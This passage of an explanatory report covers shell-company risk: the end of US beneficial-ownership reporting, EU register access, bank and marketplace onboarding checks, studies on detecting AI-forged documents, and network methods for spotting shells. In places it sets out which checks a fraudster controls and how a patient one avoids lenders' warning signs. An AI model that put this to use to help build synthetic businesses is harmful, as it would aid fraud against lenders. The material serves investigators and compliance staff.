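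FinCEN will also delete what Americans have already filed. Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz (2026), in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, say it will go through the database once, picking out records by signs such as a US passport or driver's licence. Randall (2026), in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*, puts the number of reports at about 15 million and expects the deletion by February 2027.

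The Treasury's main argument is that reporting burdens honest firms. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the rule spares millions of law-abiding owners a burdensome requirement "without compromising our national security". The Act lets the Treasury secretary exempt a class of companies if their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to national security and law enforcement agencies. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security must also agree. The Treasury concluded that domestic companies as a whole met this test.

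Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026. The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026) sets out both positions. The dispute depends largely on how large a "class" can be. The states argue that an exemption for more than 99.9% of the companies covered is a repeal, which only Congress can enact. They also object to the deletion, because the Act requires FinCEN to keep reports for at least five years after a company terminates, and an exempted company has not terminated. If the deletion goes ahead and the states then win, the companies would presumably have to file again.

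The critics include some who do not usually oppose the Treasury. In CPA Practice Advisor's *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting*, Frank Russo, an adviser at the Conservative Political Action Conference, said the underlying law was still valuable and the Treasury had failed to strike the right balance. Nelson Bunn, speaking for prosecutors, said the exemption made it harder for investigators of shell companies to tell criminals from legitimate businesses.

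Under the rule, a company like Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals no longer has to tell the federal government who owns it. This changes little for ordinary buyers and suppliers, who could never search the database. The reports were also the companies' own declarations, so they had the same weaknesses as Britain's unverified register. Investigators lose more, because even a false declaration can give them a lead and an offence to pursue. Banks must still ask corporate customers about their owners when opening an account, but they lose a federal record to check the answers against.

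### Restricted access in the European Union

EU countries collect the names of companies' beneficial owners, but who may see them has been disputed. A 2018 directive opened the registers of these names to everyone. In November 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down this public access, ruling that it interfered too much with owners' privacy and the protection of their personal data. Luxembourg and the Netherlands, among others, closed their registers to the public within days.

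A directive adopted in 2024 gives direct access to authorities, and to banks and other firms with anti-money-laundering duties when they check customers. Anyone else must show a legitimate interest. Journalists and campaigners who work on financial crime qualify, as does a person who is likely to do business with a company and wants to rule out a link to money laundering. A cautious buyer can therefore apply, but the form and the wait will put off many people who would have run a free search. Member states had until July 2026 to write these access rules into national law.

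The same package moves the registers towards verifying what they record. The directive gives the bodies that run them powers to check what companies submit, including by inspecting premises. An accompanying regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, sets a common ownership threshold of 25% and requires nominee directors and shareholders to disclose whom they act for. It also requires banks to report differences between a register and their own findings. The nominee rule addresses the gap that identity checks leave open, but it relies on honest disclosure from people who may be paid to conceal the owner.

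The European Commission's 2026 proposal for "EU Inc.", an optional company form with common rules across the Union, would let founders register a company online within 48 hours. Forming a company has traditionally taken longer in countries such as Germany, where a notary authenticates the founding documents and a court keeps the register. Two days is long enough to verify a founder's identity electronically and screen the name against sanctions lists, but not to find out who is paying the founder or whether the business will ever trade.

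## Business verification at banks and marketplaces, and forged documents

When a company applies for a bank account, software can look up its register entry in seconds. The bank then has to find out what the register leaves open. Suppose a small tile importer with two owners applies online. The order varies between banks, and marketplaces skip some steps, but the application usually goes through something like this:

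1. Application form. One of the owners types in the company's name, registration number, address, line of business, expected turnover and owners. The applicant controls all of it.
2. Register match. Software compares the form with the company register. The company supplied most of the register entry too, so a match mainly shows that it gave the same details twice. Someone impersonating an honest firm can copy the details from the public register and match perfectly.
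3. Tax number. The bank checks that the number belongs to a company of that name. The tax office issues the number, but it generally relies on what the applicant told it.
4. Address and telephone. The bank checks that the address exists and suits the business, and may ring the number. The applicant chooses both and can rent either.
5. Web review. A clerk or an AI assistant reads the website, the reviews and the search results. The applicant writes the website and may have planted some of the rest.
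6. Documents. The importer uploads a utility bill, some bank statements and perhaps a supplier's invoice. Other organisations issued the originals, but the files reach the bank through the applicant, who can alter them on the way.
7. Identity checks on the owners. Each owner photographs a passport or driving licence and takes a selfie. The applicant decides who appears as an owner and which device sends the pictures.
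8. Sanctions screening. Software compares the owners' names and birth dates with official lists of people and companies that the bank may not serve. The applicant can't edit the lists but does supply the names, and an invented person is unlikely to be on any list.
9. Risk score. The bank's software combines the results and approves the application, rejects it or passes it to a member of staff. The applicant controls many of the inputs but not the weight that each one gets.
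10. Monitoring. Once the account is open, the bank compares payments with the stated business. A tile importer should be paying tile makers and freight firms. The customer decides which payments to make, but they take real money and need someone at the other end.

The applicant has no access to the tax office's files or the sanctions lists, but the bank searches both using details the applicant supplied. Someone who invents one consistent set of details can therefore pass most of the checks at once. A risk score that treats each pass as separate evidence will overstate how likely the company is to be real. Monitoring is harder to satisfy because passing it takes money and months, but it starts only after the bank has accepted the company as a customer.

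### What the law requires

Banks run these checks because anti-money-laundering law requires them to. Under the international standards, a bank must identify a corporate customer and verify its identity from reliable, independent sources. It must also find out who owns the company, understand what the account is for, and keep monitoring it. A bank statement comes from an independent source, but an applicant who uploads one has had the chance to alter it.

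American rules also require a company opening an account to name everyone who holds at least 25% of it and one person who runs it. The bank must verify these people's identities, but it may take the company's word that they are the owners unless it has reason to doubt this. A paid nominee with a genuine passport can therefore satisfy the rule.

Marketplaces have lighter duties than banks. Since February 2024, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required online marketplaces to collect each trader's name, contact details, identity document, payment account and any trade register number. The trader must also promise to sell only lawful products. The marketplace must make "best efforts" to assess whether the information is reliable, using free official databases or supporting documents from the trader. Small marketplaces are exempt.

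The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, covers sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue from new goods in a 12-month period. Marketplaces must collect and verify these sellers' bank details, tax numbers and contact details. Sellers earning $20,000 or more a year on a marketplace must also disclose their name and contact details to buyers. A seller who disappears after 199 sales at $100 each never triggers the duty to verify, although a marketplace may choose to check earlier. The Act also presumes that information on a valid government tax document is correct as of its date, so the marketplace has to be able to tell a valid document from a forged one.

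### Companies built to default

A synthetic business can pass all of these checks and behave well for months. The Federal Reserve's *Fake Companies, Real Risk* illustrates this with an invented company, America LLC. A criminal registers the company with a state, applies online for a tax number, and sets up a website with a phone number and descriptions of its services. The criminal then opens a business account and makes transactions so that the company looks legitimate and builds a credit history.

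Next, the company applies for a $250,000 loan, supposedly for marketing. The guarantor is a synthetic identity (a person made up from real and false details), and the financial statements and tax returns are false. The lender finds nothing suspicious and pays out. The money goes immediately to cryptocurrency wallets and to money mules, people who pass on illicit funds. The company makes no repayments, and when the lender investigates, it finds that neither the owner nor the guarantor exists.

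Standard checks can miss a fabricated company because the records they compare all go back to the same false details. The Federal Reserve points out that business registration was not designed to catch such details. The credit history is also misleading because the fraudster deliberately pays on time. In the meantime, nobody complains, as a victim of identity theft might. Small firms often fail without any fraud, so a lender that doesn't investigate may record the loss as an ordinary bad debt.

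A $250,000 loan is large enough to justify a good deal of preparation by a fraudster. Even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the average return would be $2,500 per attempt.

The Federal Reserve lists warning signs for lenders, but a patient fraudster can avoid several of them. One is a missing or generic website, which AI can now fix for almost nothing. Another is an immediate, aggressive request for credit, which a fraudster can avoid by waiting six months. An address at a private house is also on the list, but many honest owners work from home. Details that several companies share, such as a phone number, look more useful. Criminals often apply to several lenders with the same or similar information, so lenders can catch some of them by comparing tax numbers, email addresses and phone numbers with other lenders.

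### How examiners look for forgeries

Documents differ in what a forger has to get right. In a bank statement, each balance must follow from the one before and the account number must match throughout. A utility bill, which banks commonly accept as proof of address, is easier to fake because only the name, address and date matter. Invoices have no standard form, and a cooperating supplier can issue a genuine one for goods that nobody shipped. Examining the file will not reveal this. Certificates for insurance or quality management usually carry a number that the issuer can look up, which is often quicker than forensic work. Identity cards have holograms and very fine printing, but a photograph of the card loses much of that protection.

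Forensic examination often starts with the file's metadata, which in a PDF usually includes the program that produced it and the date. If a statement is supposed to have come directly from a bank's system but the metadata lists a consumer editing program, the checker should find out why. The reason may be innocent, since honest applicants also merge and re-save files. A careful forger can also alter the metadata. Clumsier edits can be visible in the fonts, for example when a replaced digit is slightly heavier than the digits around it.

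Software can also check whether a document's contents are consistent. It can add up the items, recalculate the tax, follow the running balance and compare account numbers across pages.

Forgery detectors can look for traces in the pixels of photographs and scans. Cameras leave a faint pattern of noise, and the common JPEG format compresses images in small blocks. If someone edits part of a picture and saves it again, the noise or compression in that part may differ from the rest in ways the eye cannot see. Image generators also leave statistical patterns, which detectors learn to recognize from examples.

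### What human reviewers notice

For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with 47 genuine financial documents, including bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms. They used AI agents to create 134 forged PDFs by replacing the holder's identity with those of three invented loan applicants, keeping every amount, date and balance, along with the original fonts and layout. Three people who had worked as underwriters or loan processors each reviewed one applicant's package without knowing that it had been altered.

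Reviewers cited evidence of the forgery in only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%). In all 14, the evidence was mismatched identifiers, such as two different account numbers on one statement. The editing process had introduced these mismatches by accident, and the researchers knowingly left them in. Reviewers reported the mismatch in 9 of the 23 cases where it appeared within a single file, and in 5 of the 78 where they had to compare files to see it. They never identified a forgery in the 31 files without a mismatch.

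Reviewers also complained about the look of some documents, for instance about transactions that seemed cropped. The genuine originals looked the same.

The study had only three reviewers, each paid a flat fee of $25 or $30, so they can't represent the profession. It also included no unaltered documents, so it couldn't measure how often they would have raised false alarms. The study is more useful for showing which clues people noticed than for its 10.6% figure. A lender can use software to compare every name and number across a package, which is tedious for people, but a forger who makes all the identifiers agree will pass that check too.

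People did better with receipts that an older AI system had generated from scratch. In *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), 30 people rated the realism of 935 such receipts and 300 real ones. If a rating of three or less out of five counts as calling a receipt fake, they caught 77% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the real ones. They spent a median of 14 seconds on each image and judged only its appearance.

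The best of five AI models, Claude Sonnet 4, caught 97% of the fake receipts and wrongly flagged 7% of the real ones. It reported that the sums were wrong in nearly all the fakes, because the image generator had drawn plausible numbers without calculating them. Other models were of little use. Grok 4 flagged 90% of the real receipts along with almost all the fakes, and LLaMA 4 Scout missed 89% of the fakes.

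Wrong sums are a temporary weakness in forged documents, since a forger can calculate the totals first. When Zhang and colleagues simulated this by discarding detections that rested on arithmetic alone, Claude's combined score for catching fakes and avoiding false alarms fell only from 0.975 to 0.918. It could still use other clues, such as implausible addresses. These clues would help less with an edited copy of a real document, in which the address and the sums may both be genuine.

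Forgeries made with a newer generator were much harder to spot. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports a test with more than 3,000 receipts and forms in which OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 had replaced small details such as totals and dates. Participants correctly identified the fakes 50.1% of the time, about the same as chance. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies on AI-generated content in general, also found that people do not reliably beat chance.

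Personal experience is a poor guide to how convincing forgeries can be, because a reviewer who accepts a good one goes on believing it was real. This limits the reassurance offered by practitioners who are less worried, such as one contributor to guidance from ICAEW, the British accountancy body, who had yet to see an AI-generated receipt that would fool them.

### How well software detects forgeries

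Detectors tend to do well on forgeries like those they were trained on and much worse on others. In *Detect Any AI-Counterfeited Text Image*, Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained eight detectors on a very large collection of images containing text to classify each image as real, entirely generated, or partly edited. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test with equal numbers of real and fake images. They tested nine existing detectors without further training, then trained their own on documents.

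| Test | Accuracy | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues: fakes from generators used in training | 92–93% | 33% |
| Qu and colleagues: fakes from other generators | 75–81% | 33% |
| Qu and colleagues: fakes that people made with commercial apps | 59–62% | 33% |
| Fu and colleagues: best existing detector, average of 17 tests | 70% | 50% |
| Fu and colleagues: detector trained on documents, same average | 85% | 50% |
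| Fu and colleagues: the same detector on digital documents edited with Nano Banana 2 | 50% | 50% |

The fakes from commercial apps are probably the closest to what a bank receives. Qu and colleagues suggest that they are harder to detect because the apps use private generators and then process the pictures, which hides traces.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for business verification, because companies often upload documents that have never been on paper. No detector that Fu and colleagues tried scored above about 51% on these edits by Nano Banana 2, a Google image model. On documents generated entirely by GPT-Image-2, eight of the nine existing detectors scored between 47% and 51%, while the one trained on documents reached 84%. Detection is difficult partly because documents are mostly blank. Detectors commonly examine a patch from the middle of the image, but the useful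 traces tend to cluster around the text.

Some detection methods miss forgeries because of their settings. *DocForge-Bench* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 published methods on older kinds of forgery and found that none worked reliably without adjustment. The methods often scored altered pixels higher than genuine ones, but not high enough to flag them. Their standard cut-off suits photographs in which a forger has changed 10–30% of the image, whereas a forged document may differ from the original in less than 1% of its pixels. Resetting the cut-off using ten sample documents recovered roughly half of the lost performance in the cases tested.

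Simiao Ren, of the detection company Scam.ai, is a lead or corresponding author on the loan-document, receipt and *DocForge-Bench* studies. Because Scam.ai sells detection, it benefits when human reviewers and rival methods look weak. The two studies in the table come from university researchers working with the Chinese technology companies Baidu and Ant Group, and their findings are consistent with those of Ren's studies.

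Even a good detector produces many false alarms when forgeries are rare. In the marketplace with 10,000 applicants, 200 of them fake, suppose everyone uploads one document and only the fakes' documents are forged. A detector as accurate as Claude was on receipts would catch 194 fakes and flag 686 honest firms, so about 22% of its alarms would be correct. A detector that was right 70% of the time on both forged and genuine documents would miss 60 fakes and flag 2,940 honest firms, so fewer than one in 20 of its alarms would be correct. A marketplace could reasonably use the first detector to decide which documents to confirm with their issuers, but the second would flag too many for its staff to handle.

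### Identity documents and faces

Some evidence suggests that AI-forged identity cards are a smaller danger than they seem. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested publicly available image generators and found that they could copy a document's general look but not its structural and forensic details. However, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *FantasyID*, printed invented identity cards, photographed or scanned them, and altered the images with generative tools. Leading detectors struggled to spot the alterations.

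The two results are compatible because generating a whole card with every detail correct is harder than changing the face and name in a picture of an existing one. A bank that accepts photographs also can't tilt the card to see the hologram.

OnlyFake sold pictures of fake identity documents to people who needed to pass identity checks. In *An AI Fraud Kingpin's Confessions* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media, OnlyFake's creator, Yurii Nazarenko, says he began by making fakes by hand. A good one could take him a week. He then built a website that filled in templates automatically, and later added generative AI. Customers paid about $15 for a picture that looked like a scan or a snapshot of a real card on a table. Users included North Korean IT workers with false identities.

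Nazarenko pleaded guilty in the United States in February 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* that the site produced at least 10,000 documents, including passports for about 56 countries besides the United States, and sold packages of up to 1,000. He agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds. At $15 each, 10,000 documents would have brought in only $150,000, so the true number may be much higher, or the cryptocurrency that customers paid with may have risen in value. These figures don't show how many of the fakes got past a bank.

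Many remote checks also require a selfie, which software compares with the photo on the document. If a forger has put their own face on someone else's licence, the selfie will match. Reading the chip in a modern passport prevents this, because the issuing state has digitally signed the photo stored on it, but many driving licences have no chip.

A liveness test then tries to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera, for instance by asking them to turn their head. An attacker can hold up a photograph, a mask or a screen, or can replace the camera's feed with generated video before it reaches the bank. The main international standard for testing these systems, ISO/IEC 30107-3, specifies how to measure how often they accept attacks and reject honest people. It covers only what someone presents to the camera, so a good result gives a bank little assurance that the system would detect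 replaced video.

ACAMS, an association of financial-crime professionals, warns that fraudsters increasingly defeat liveness tests, but it gives no test results. It also quotes an unnamed industry leader who called documentary identification "essentially useless". That is an overstatement for passports with chips, but a fair concern for a photograph of a driving licence. Face checks also won't stop someone recruited as a "ghost director".

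### What surveys say about prevalence

Many figures on fake companies come from surveys, which mostly measure concern. Fox Business' *AI makes it easier for fraudsters to create fake companies* describes a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners and Thomson Reuters. In it, 61% of businesses said that taking on a new vendor was moderately or extremely challenging, and 52% said the same of new customers. Their top two concerns were synthetic businesses and possible regulatory penalties. In an ACAMS survey that collected 1,389 responses in September and October 2025, 75% rated criminal use of generative AI as a high or very high risk.

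These results can show what fraud staff worry about and, if the same questions are repeated, whether the worry is growing, but not what share of companies are fake. A manager may find vendors challenging because of paperwork, or may fear synthetic businesses after reading about them without ever having encountered one. Respondents also can't report fakes they approved without noticing. Thomson Reuters sells tools for this problem, which gives it a reason to publicise the concern.

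A bank could get a better figure by picking 1,000 approved business accounts at random and investigating each one thoroughly, with visits and calls to third parties. If 20 turned out to be fake, the true share among its approved accounts would probably be between 1% and 3%. The bank could also see which checks those 20 had passed. At $250 per investigation, the total cost would be $250,000, the same amount as the loan to America LLC.

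## Finding shell companies in ownership and transaction data

At $250 a company, a bank can investigate only a sample of its customers. It can choose which ones to investigate by comparing each company with millions of others. A shell company's register entry may look ordinary until someone notices 8,000 similar entries at the same address. Most shells are lawful, so a bank still has to investigate the companies this search finds before concluding that any are fraudulent.

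### Red flags

The simplest method is a list of warning signs that software can check for every company on a register.

| Red flag | Why it suggests a shell | Honest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Address shared with thousands of companies | An agent may be forming companies in bulk | Many small firms use their accountant's address |
| Director with hundreds of posts | The director may be a nominee | Large groups appoint the same people to every subsidiary |
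| No staff | There may be no business to run | Holding companies and one-person firms need none |
| Dormant accounts | The company reports no trading | The owner may be reserving a name |
| Money leaves as soon as it arrives | The account may be a conduit | Payroll firms and ticket agents pass money on too |

The data company Moody's sells a set of such rules. According to Fortune (2024), running them on some 472 million companies turned up 22,000 entities with an address at Egypt's pyramids, one person with 5,751 roles at 2,883 entities, a Chinese textile manufacturer that reported revenue of over $2 billion with one employee, and thousands of directors under the age of five. Some of these oddities are probably typing errors.

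*Looking inside the shell*, from Moody's, reports that 19 million companies raised one flag, more than 900,000 raised two or more, and six raised five. Requiring at least two flags shortens the list by about 95%, but these figures don't show how many of the flagged companies were shells.

Shared addresses can expose bulk registration. Credit Connect's *Insolvency Service shuts two more businesses exploiting UK business register* describes action against five British firms that had registered more than 12,000 companies, mostly from China. Three of the firms had put more than 8,500 companies at one address in South Croydon. But legitimate corporate groups also have many registrations. *The UK's 100 biggest businesses hide behind 37,000 company registrations* (Ingham, 2026) reports an analysis that found more than 3,800 entries for one large business.

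Another common flag is a short lifespan. *The High Street Laundromat*, from the anti-money-laundering software vendor SmartSearch, identifies 3,097 suspected shells among British hair and beauty businesses and convenience stores. Asian Trader reports that these companies lasted an average of 170 to 194 days, depending on the sector, and clustered at the same addresses. They are still only suspected of being shells, and a genuine barber's shop that failed in its first six months and used its accountant's address would look much the same.

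Contradictions between records are usually more informative than a single odd value. If a company files dormant accounts while money moves through its bank account, at least one of those records needs explaining. Tax Policy Associates found sixteen fake banks through such a mismatch. A British company needs permission to put "bank" in its name, but not to choose banking as its category on the register.

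Records of the registrar's actions can also be useful flags, because the company doesn't write them. If a company has no right to use an address, Companies House can replace it with a default address of its own. Tax Policy Associates reports that the fraud specialist Graham Barrow found 51,910 companies for which Companies House had replaced the registered office, the correspondence address and the controlling owner's address on the same day.

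Rules alone can flag more cases than investigators can check. *A network and machine learning approach to detect Value Added Tax fraud* (2021) reports that Bulgaria's tax agency marked 15,000 returns a month as high-risk, narrowed them to 500, and confirmed about 100 fraudsters through audits. The number of fraudsters among the other 14,500 returns is unknown.

### Why a shelf company passes the age test

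A shelf company, which sits idle until somebody buys it, passes an age check because its registration date is genuine. In two Mexican corruption cases, more than half of the shell companies were older than the period in which they won public contracts, and these older companies took more than half of the money (Nicolás-Carlock and Luna-Pla, 2023, *Organized crime behavior of shell-company networks in procurement*). A rule against new companies would therefore have let most of the money through. A few of the companies dated from the 1990s. Some may once have traded, and the study doesn't establish how many were shelf companies.

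The first tax return with sales, the first wages paid and the first payment from a customer are better evidence of a business's age than its registration date. If a company registered in 2017 replaced its name, directors and line of business in a single week six months ago, the 2017 date is weak evidence about the business it now runs.

### From single companies to networks

Analysts usually apply a rule to one company at a time, whereas they use network analysis to examine the links between companies. They represent each company, person, address and formation agent as a node, then draw lines from each director to every company that the director serves, and from each company to its address and agent. Two companies with different addresses may share a director, while one of them shares an agent with a third. The analyst can score the whole group, for example by how many of its companies closed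 within a year or how many ever reported sales.

The analyst first has to decide which entries refer to the same person. Matching too strictly splits one person into several, and matching too loosely merges different people who share a name. *BiRank vs PageRank* (2022), a study of Austrian data, notes that the country's register identifies people only by name and address. In Britain, directors have escaped matching by leaving out a middle name or changing a date of birth, according to Solicitors Journal's *Companies House and the architecture of financial crime*, so investigators can underestimate the size of a network. Identity verification should help with this.

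The next step is to group the companies. The simplest rule puts two companies in the same group if any chain of links connects them. But an agent with many clients would then join thousands of unrelated companies into one group, so analysts often give less weight to a link through a node that has many links. Two companies that share a small flat are more likely to belong together than two that share a large agent's office.

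The same approach works on payments, with accounts as nodes and transfers as links. *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling* (2026) looks for groups of accounts that deal mostly with each other. For each group, it calculates features such as the number of currencies, the spread of payment times, and how many accounts only send or only receive. It keeps the most unusual accounts and repeats the process on them until fewer than 12% of the original accounts remain.

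Payment networks can also expose fake turnover. *Representation Learning on Graphs to Identifying Circular Trading* (2022) explains how tax evaders invoice each other and a few shell firms for sales that add no value. Suppose A bills B, B bills C, and C bills A for the same amount. The tax on each firm's sales cancels the tax on its purchases, so none of them owes anything, but all three can show a lender invoices and turnover. A lender that looks at only one firm sees a customer and a supplier, and must see the full loop to discover that no goods went anywhere.

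### Two earlier studies

Nicolás-Carlock and Luna-Pla linked shell companies that had a shareholder, administrator or legal representative in common. In the state of Puebla, 90 shells received about $26 million from 53 public agencies between 2015 and 2018. In Guanajuato, 138 shells received $23 million from 33 agencies between 2014 and 2019.

The study found no clear relation between a cluster's size and the money it took. Companies that shared no people with any other supplier took more than clusters of any size. Among the linked companies, about half of the money received came from dealings between one cluster of nine companies in Guanajuato and one group of agencies.

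Mexico's tax authorities had already listed all these companies as shells, so the study had no honest suppliers to compare them with and can't show how well links would have distinguished the shells. Ownership records were also incomplete, so some companies that looked isolated may have had unrecorded links. Even so, searching only for clusters would probably have missed a large part of the fraud.

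In *Uncovering the Size of the Illegal Corporate Service Provider Industry*, Garcia-Bernardo, Witteman and Vlaanderen (2021) investigated how many people in the Netherlands were supplying company directors without a licence. Firms there need a licence to provide nominee directors or sell ready-made companies, and the number of licensed firms had fallen from 192 in 2013 to 103 in 2020.

The researchers' data covered about 1.9 million companies and 1.4 million directors, of whom 36,543 held posts in at least three companies. They described each of these 36,543 directors with 48 indicators, including how many of the director's companies shared an address and how many had foreign owners. For each of 909 directors working for licensed providers, they found the 100 most similar directors. This flagged 3,830 people who were close to at least three licensed directors. Removing the 886 who were licensed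 themselves left 2,944 candidates.

The team investigated 100 of the candidates by hand, using websites, LinkedIn profiles and court cases, and judged 11 very likely to be operating without a licence. A second method, meant to catch people the first had missed, produced 3,677 more candidates, but only one in a sample of 100 looked unlicensed. Combining both results, the team estimated that there were 402 unlicensed providers, with a 95% range of 212 to 668, serving about 2,400 companies. No court had ruled on the researchers' judgements.

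Most of the flagged candidates were false alarms or impossible to classify. That was acceptable for estimating the size of a hidden industry, since a random sample of directors would have needed to be 11 times larger for similar precision. But a bank that closed the accounts of everyone on the list would mostly punish ordinary directors.

The study also shows that counting posts is a weak test. The suspected unlicensed providers managed an average of 7.9 companies each, against 19.7 for the licensed ones, so a rule aimed at directors with hundreds of posts would miss the typical case. The right threshold also depends on the data. Fewer than 3% of the Dutch directors had posts in three or more companies. In *Who Sits Where?*, Sancheti, Karlapalem and Vemuri (2026) found that 58.6% of about 50,000 directors in an Indian dataset had two or more posts and 17% had exactly two, so over 40% had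 at least three. They built the dataset by following links between directors and companies, which tends to over-represent well-connected people.

### Models that learn from the cases already caught

Many newer systems learn from companies that investigators have already identified as fraudulent. In *Using data analytics to distinguish legitimate and illegitimate shell companies*, Tiwari, Gepp and Kumar combined network measures with machine learning and correctly classified between 88% and 98% of companies from public information alone. This accuracy is hard for a bank to interpret because illicit shells may be much rarer among its customers than in a research dataset.

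The bigger problem is that a firm without a fraud label may be honest or may just have escaped notice, as *Who's bogus?* (2018), which used tax returns from Delhi, points out. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph*, found that regulators had discovered only 30% of frauds at listed Chinese companies in the year the frauds happened. A model trained on such records learns to treat some fraudulent companies as honest.

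*Identifying tax evasion in Mexico* (2021) trained two models on companies that the authorities had caught issuing fake invoices. Out of about 7.6 million taxpayers, one model flagged 149,921 and the other flagged 128,227. Both flagged 43,650, which the study treats as the stronger suspects. This overlap is far larger than chance would produce, but both models were trained on the same cases, so they may also miss the same evaders.

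Even an accurate model may do little to improve enforcement. *Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model, trained on tax returns from an Indian state, that chose firms for inspectors to visit. The model accurately identified firms that didn't exist, but the inspections did not significantly increase the number of registrations cancelled or the amount of tax recovered. Barwahwala and colleagues attribute this to selection bias and the difficulty of fitting the model into the tax department's existing procedures.

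Banks can see payments as they happen. Bonato and Szava (2025), in *Network Embedding Analysis for Anti-Money Laundering Detection*, used anonymised data from the Dutch bank Rabobank, with over a million accounts and 1.7 million links. They started from suspicious loops of payments and looked for accounts that mattered to the network's structure but scored low on the usual measures of importance. But a single bank sees only part of most schemes. *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (2025) argues that this causes missed cases and false alarms, because a pattern may be visible only when several banks combine their records.

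### When the owner has no other links

Some owners leave no trace that a network method could find. *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered* (Bingham, 2026) tested this on the offshore leaks published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which cover 814,344 companies and other entities, along with their officers, addresses and agents. Bingham hid all 84,172 links between beneficial owners and their companies, then tried to recover them from the rest of the data.

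Suppose two owners, Ana and Ben, have no recorded links once the ownership links are hidden. Swapping them would leave the network unchanged, so a method that uses only the pattern of links must give both the same score as the possible owner of any company. If Ana is the real owner, the method can do no better than guess between them, and with 1,000 such people it has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking Ana alone at the top. A more powerful model doesn't help, because the record contains no information that distinguishes them.

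The same argument applies to owners who have links but whose surroundings in the network are identical. In general, the more owners share the same surroundings, the harder each one is to identify.

Bingham paired each real owner with a decoy who had a similar number of links, then checked whether the real owner was closer to the company in the network. Ties counted as half a success.

| Owner's other recorded links | Ownership links tested | Success rate |
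|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,303 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 32,614 | 55.9% |
| 2–3 | 29,542 | 66.5% |
| 4–7 | 3,417 | 74.8% |
| 8–15 | 881 | 78.1% |
| 16–40 | 239 | 76.4% |
| 41 or more | 176 | 95.5% |

The first row makes up at least 20.6% of the total, since the journalists removed entries without any links before publishing the data. The 95.5% in the last row covers only 0.2% of the ownership links. In 94% of cases the owner had three links or fewer, and the success rate was at best about two in three. Choosing between two people is also much easier than finding one among hundreds of thousands.

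Links help only if they lead towards the right company. In the Pandora Papers leak, owners often had links to addresses and agents that served other companies. Even for owners with 16 to 40 links, the figure stayed at 50%.

Names and outside records seldom helped distinguish between owners with no links. Of these owners, 94.6% had a name that appeared nowhere else in the data, and only 0.04% of all owners' names matched a US sanctions list. A public ownership register would supply the missing links directly, but the offshore centres in the leaks, such as the British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands, don't publish one.

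Claims that software can unmask hidden owners need careful checking. When Bingham chose decoys (people who were not the owner) that already had a connection to the company, the success rate appeared to rise from 57.7% to 98.9%. The model had only learned to pick the person without a connection, and the test was designed so that this was always the owner. Anyone buying such software should ask how the vendor chose the decoys in its test.

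Bingham advises investigators to focus on the agents and addresses that make concealment possible, which are easy to spot because they serve so many companies. The busiest 1% of agents accounted for 62.7% of the links between agents and companies, and one address connected about 37,000 nodes. Individual nominees are less useful targets because most appear only once or twice.

A bank can apply this advice without identifying any hidden owners by recording which agent set up each customer company and comparing how often each agent's clients prove fake. If 2% of all applicants prove fake but 20% of one agent's clients do, the bank has good reason to examine that agent's other clients. The British action against five bulk registrars follows the same approach. However, the last two firms used the same business model as the three closed before them, so shutting an agent may only move the trade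 elsewhere.

### What AI makes cheaper to vary

Nobody appears to have tested these methods against companies that AI generated to evade them, so AI's effect has to be inferred from how it changes the cost of evasion. Duplicate matching will probably be the first method to become less effective. Moody's found a firm that had registered more than 10,000 companies in nine days with the same company name, director name and address. The firm could have used AI-generated names, descriptions and faces to make those entries differ.

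Separate addresses are harder to produce than varied wording. At an illustrative price of $20 a month, separate mailboxes for 100 companies cost $24,000 a year, while one shared mailbox costs $240. Using different agents, bank accounts and verified directors adds to the cost. Shared infrastructure should therefore stay informative for longer than similar wording, as with groups of fake websites.

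An AI agent could vary the amounts and timing of a shell company's payments to avoid simple detection rules, but the money still has to enter the network of accounts and reach whoever is collecting it. Each extra account it passes through adds fees and gives a bank another chance to notice the scheme.

AI could also make it easier to keep shell companies separate. Somebody running fifty shells by hand has to remember each one's email address, phone number and filing deadlines, and will be tempted to reuse the addresses and numbers. Software can easily keep track of separate details for every company. This could increase the number of isolated companies, which took the most money in the Mexican cases and about which network analysis reveals little.

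Investigators can also use AI to find links among people and companies. In *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*, Capozzi and Helbing (2026) built a network of more than five million nodes from Swiss official notices in German, French and Italian. They used a language model to extract people and companies mentioned only in the text of the notices. On 60 test questions, the full system scored 0.83 out of 1 for correctness, compared with 0.26 for the best method that searched the notices without a network. The system makes links easier to find, but only if someone has recorded them.

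### Real companies with almost no people

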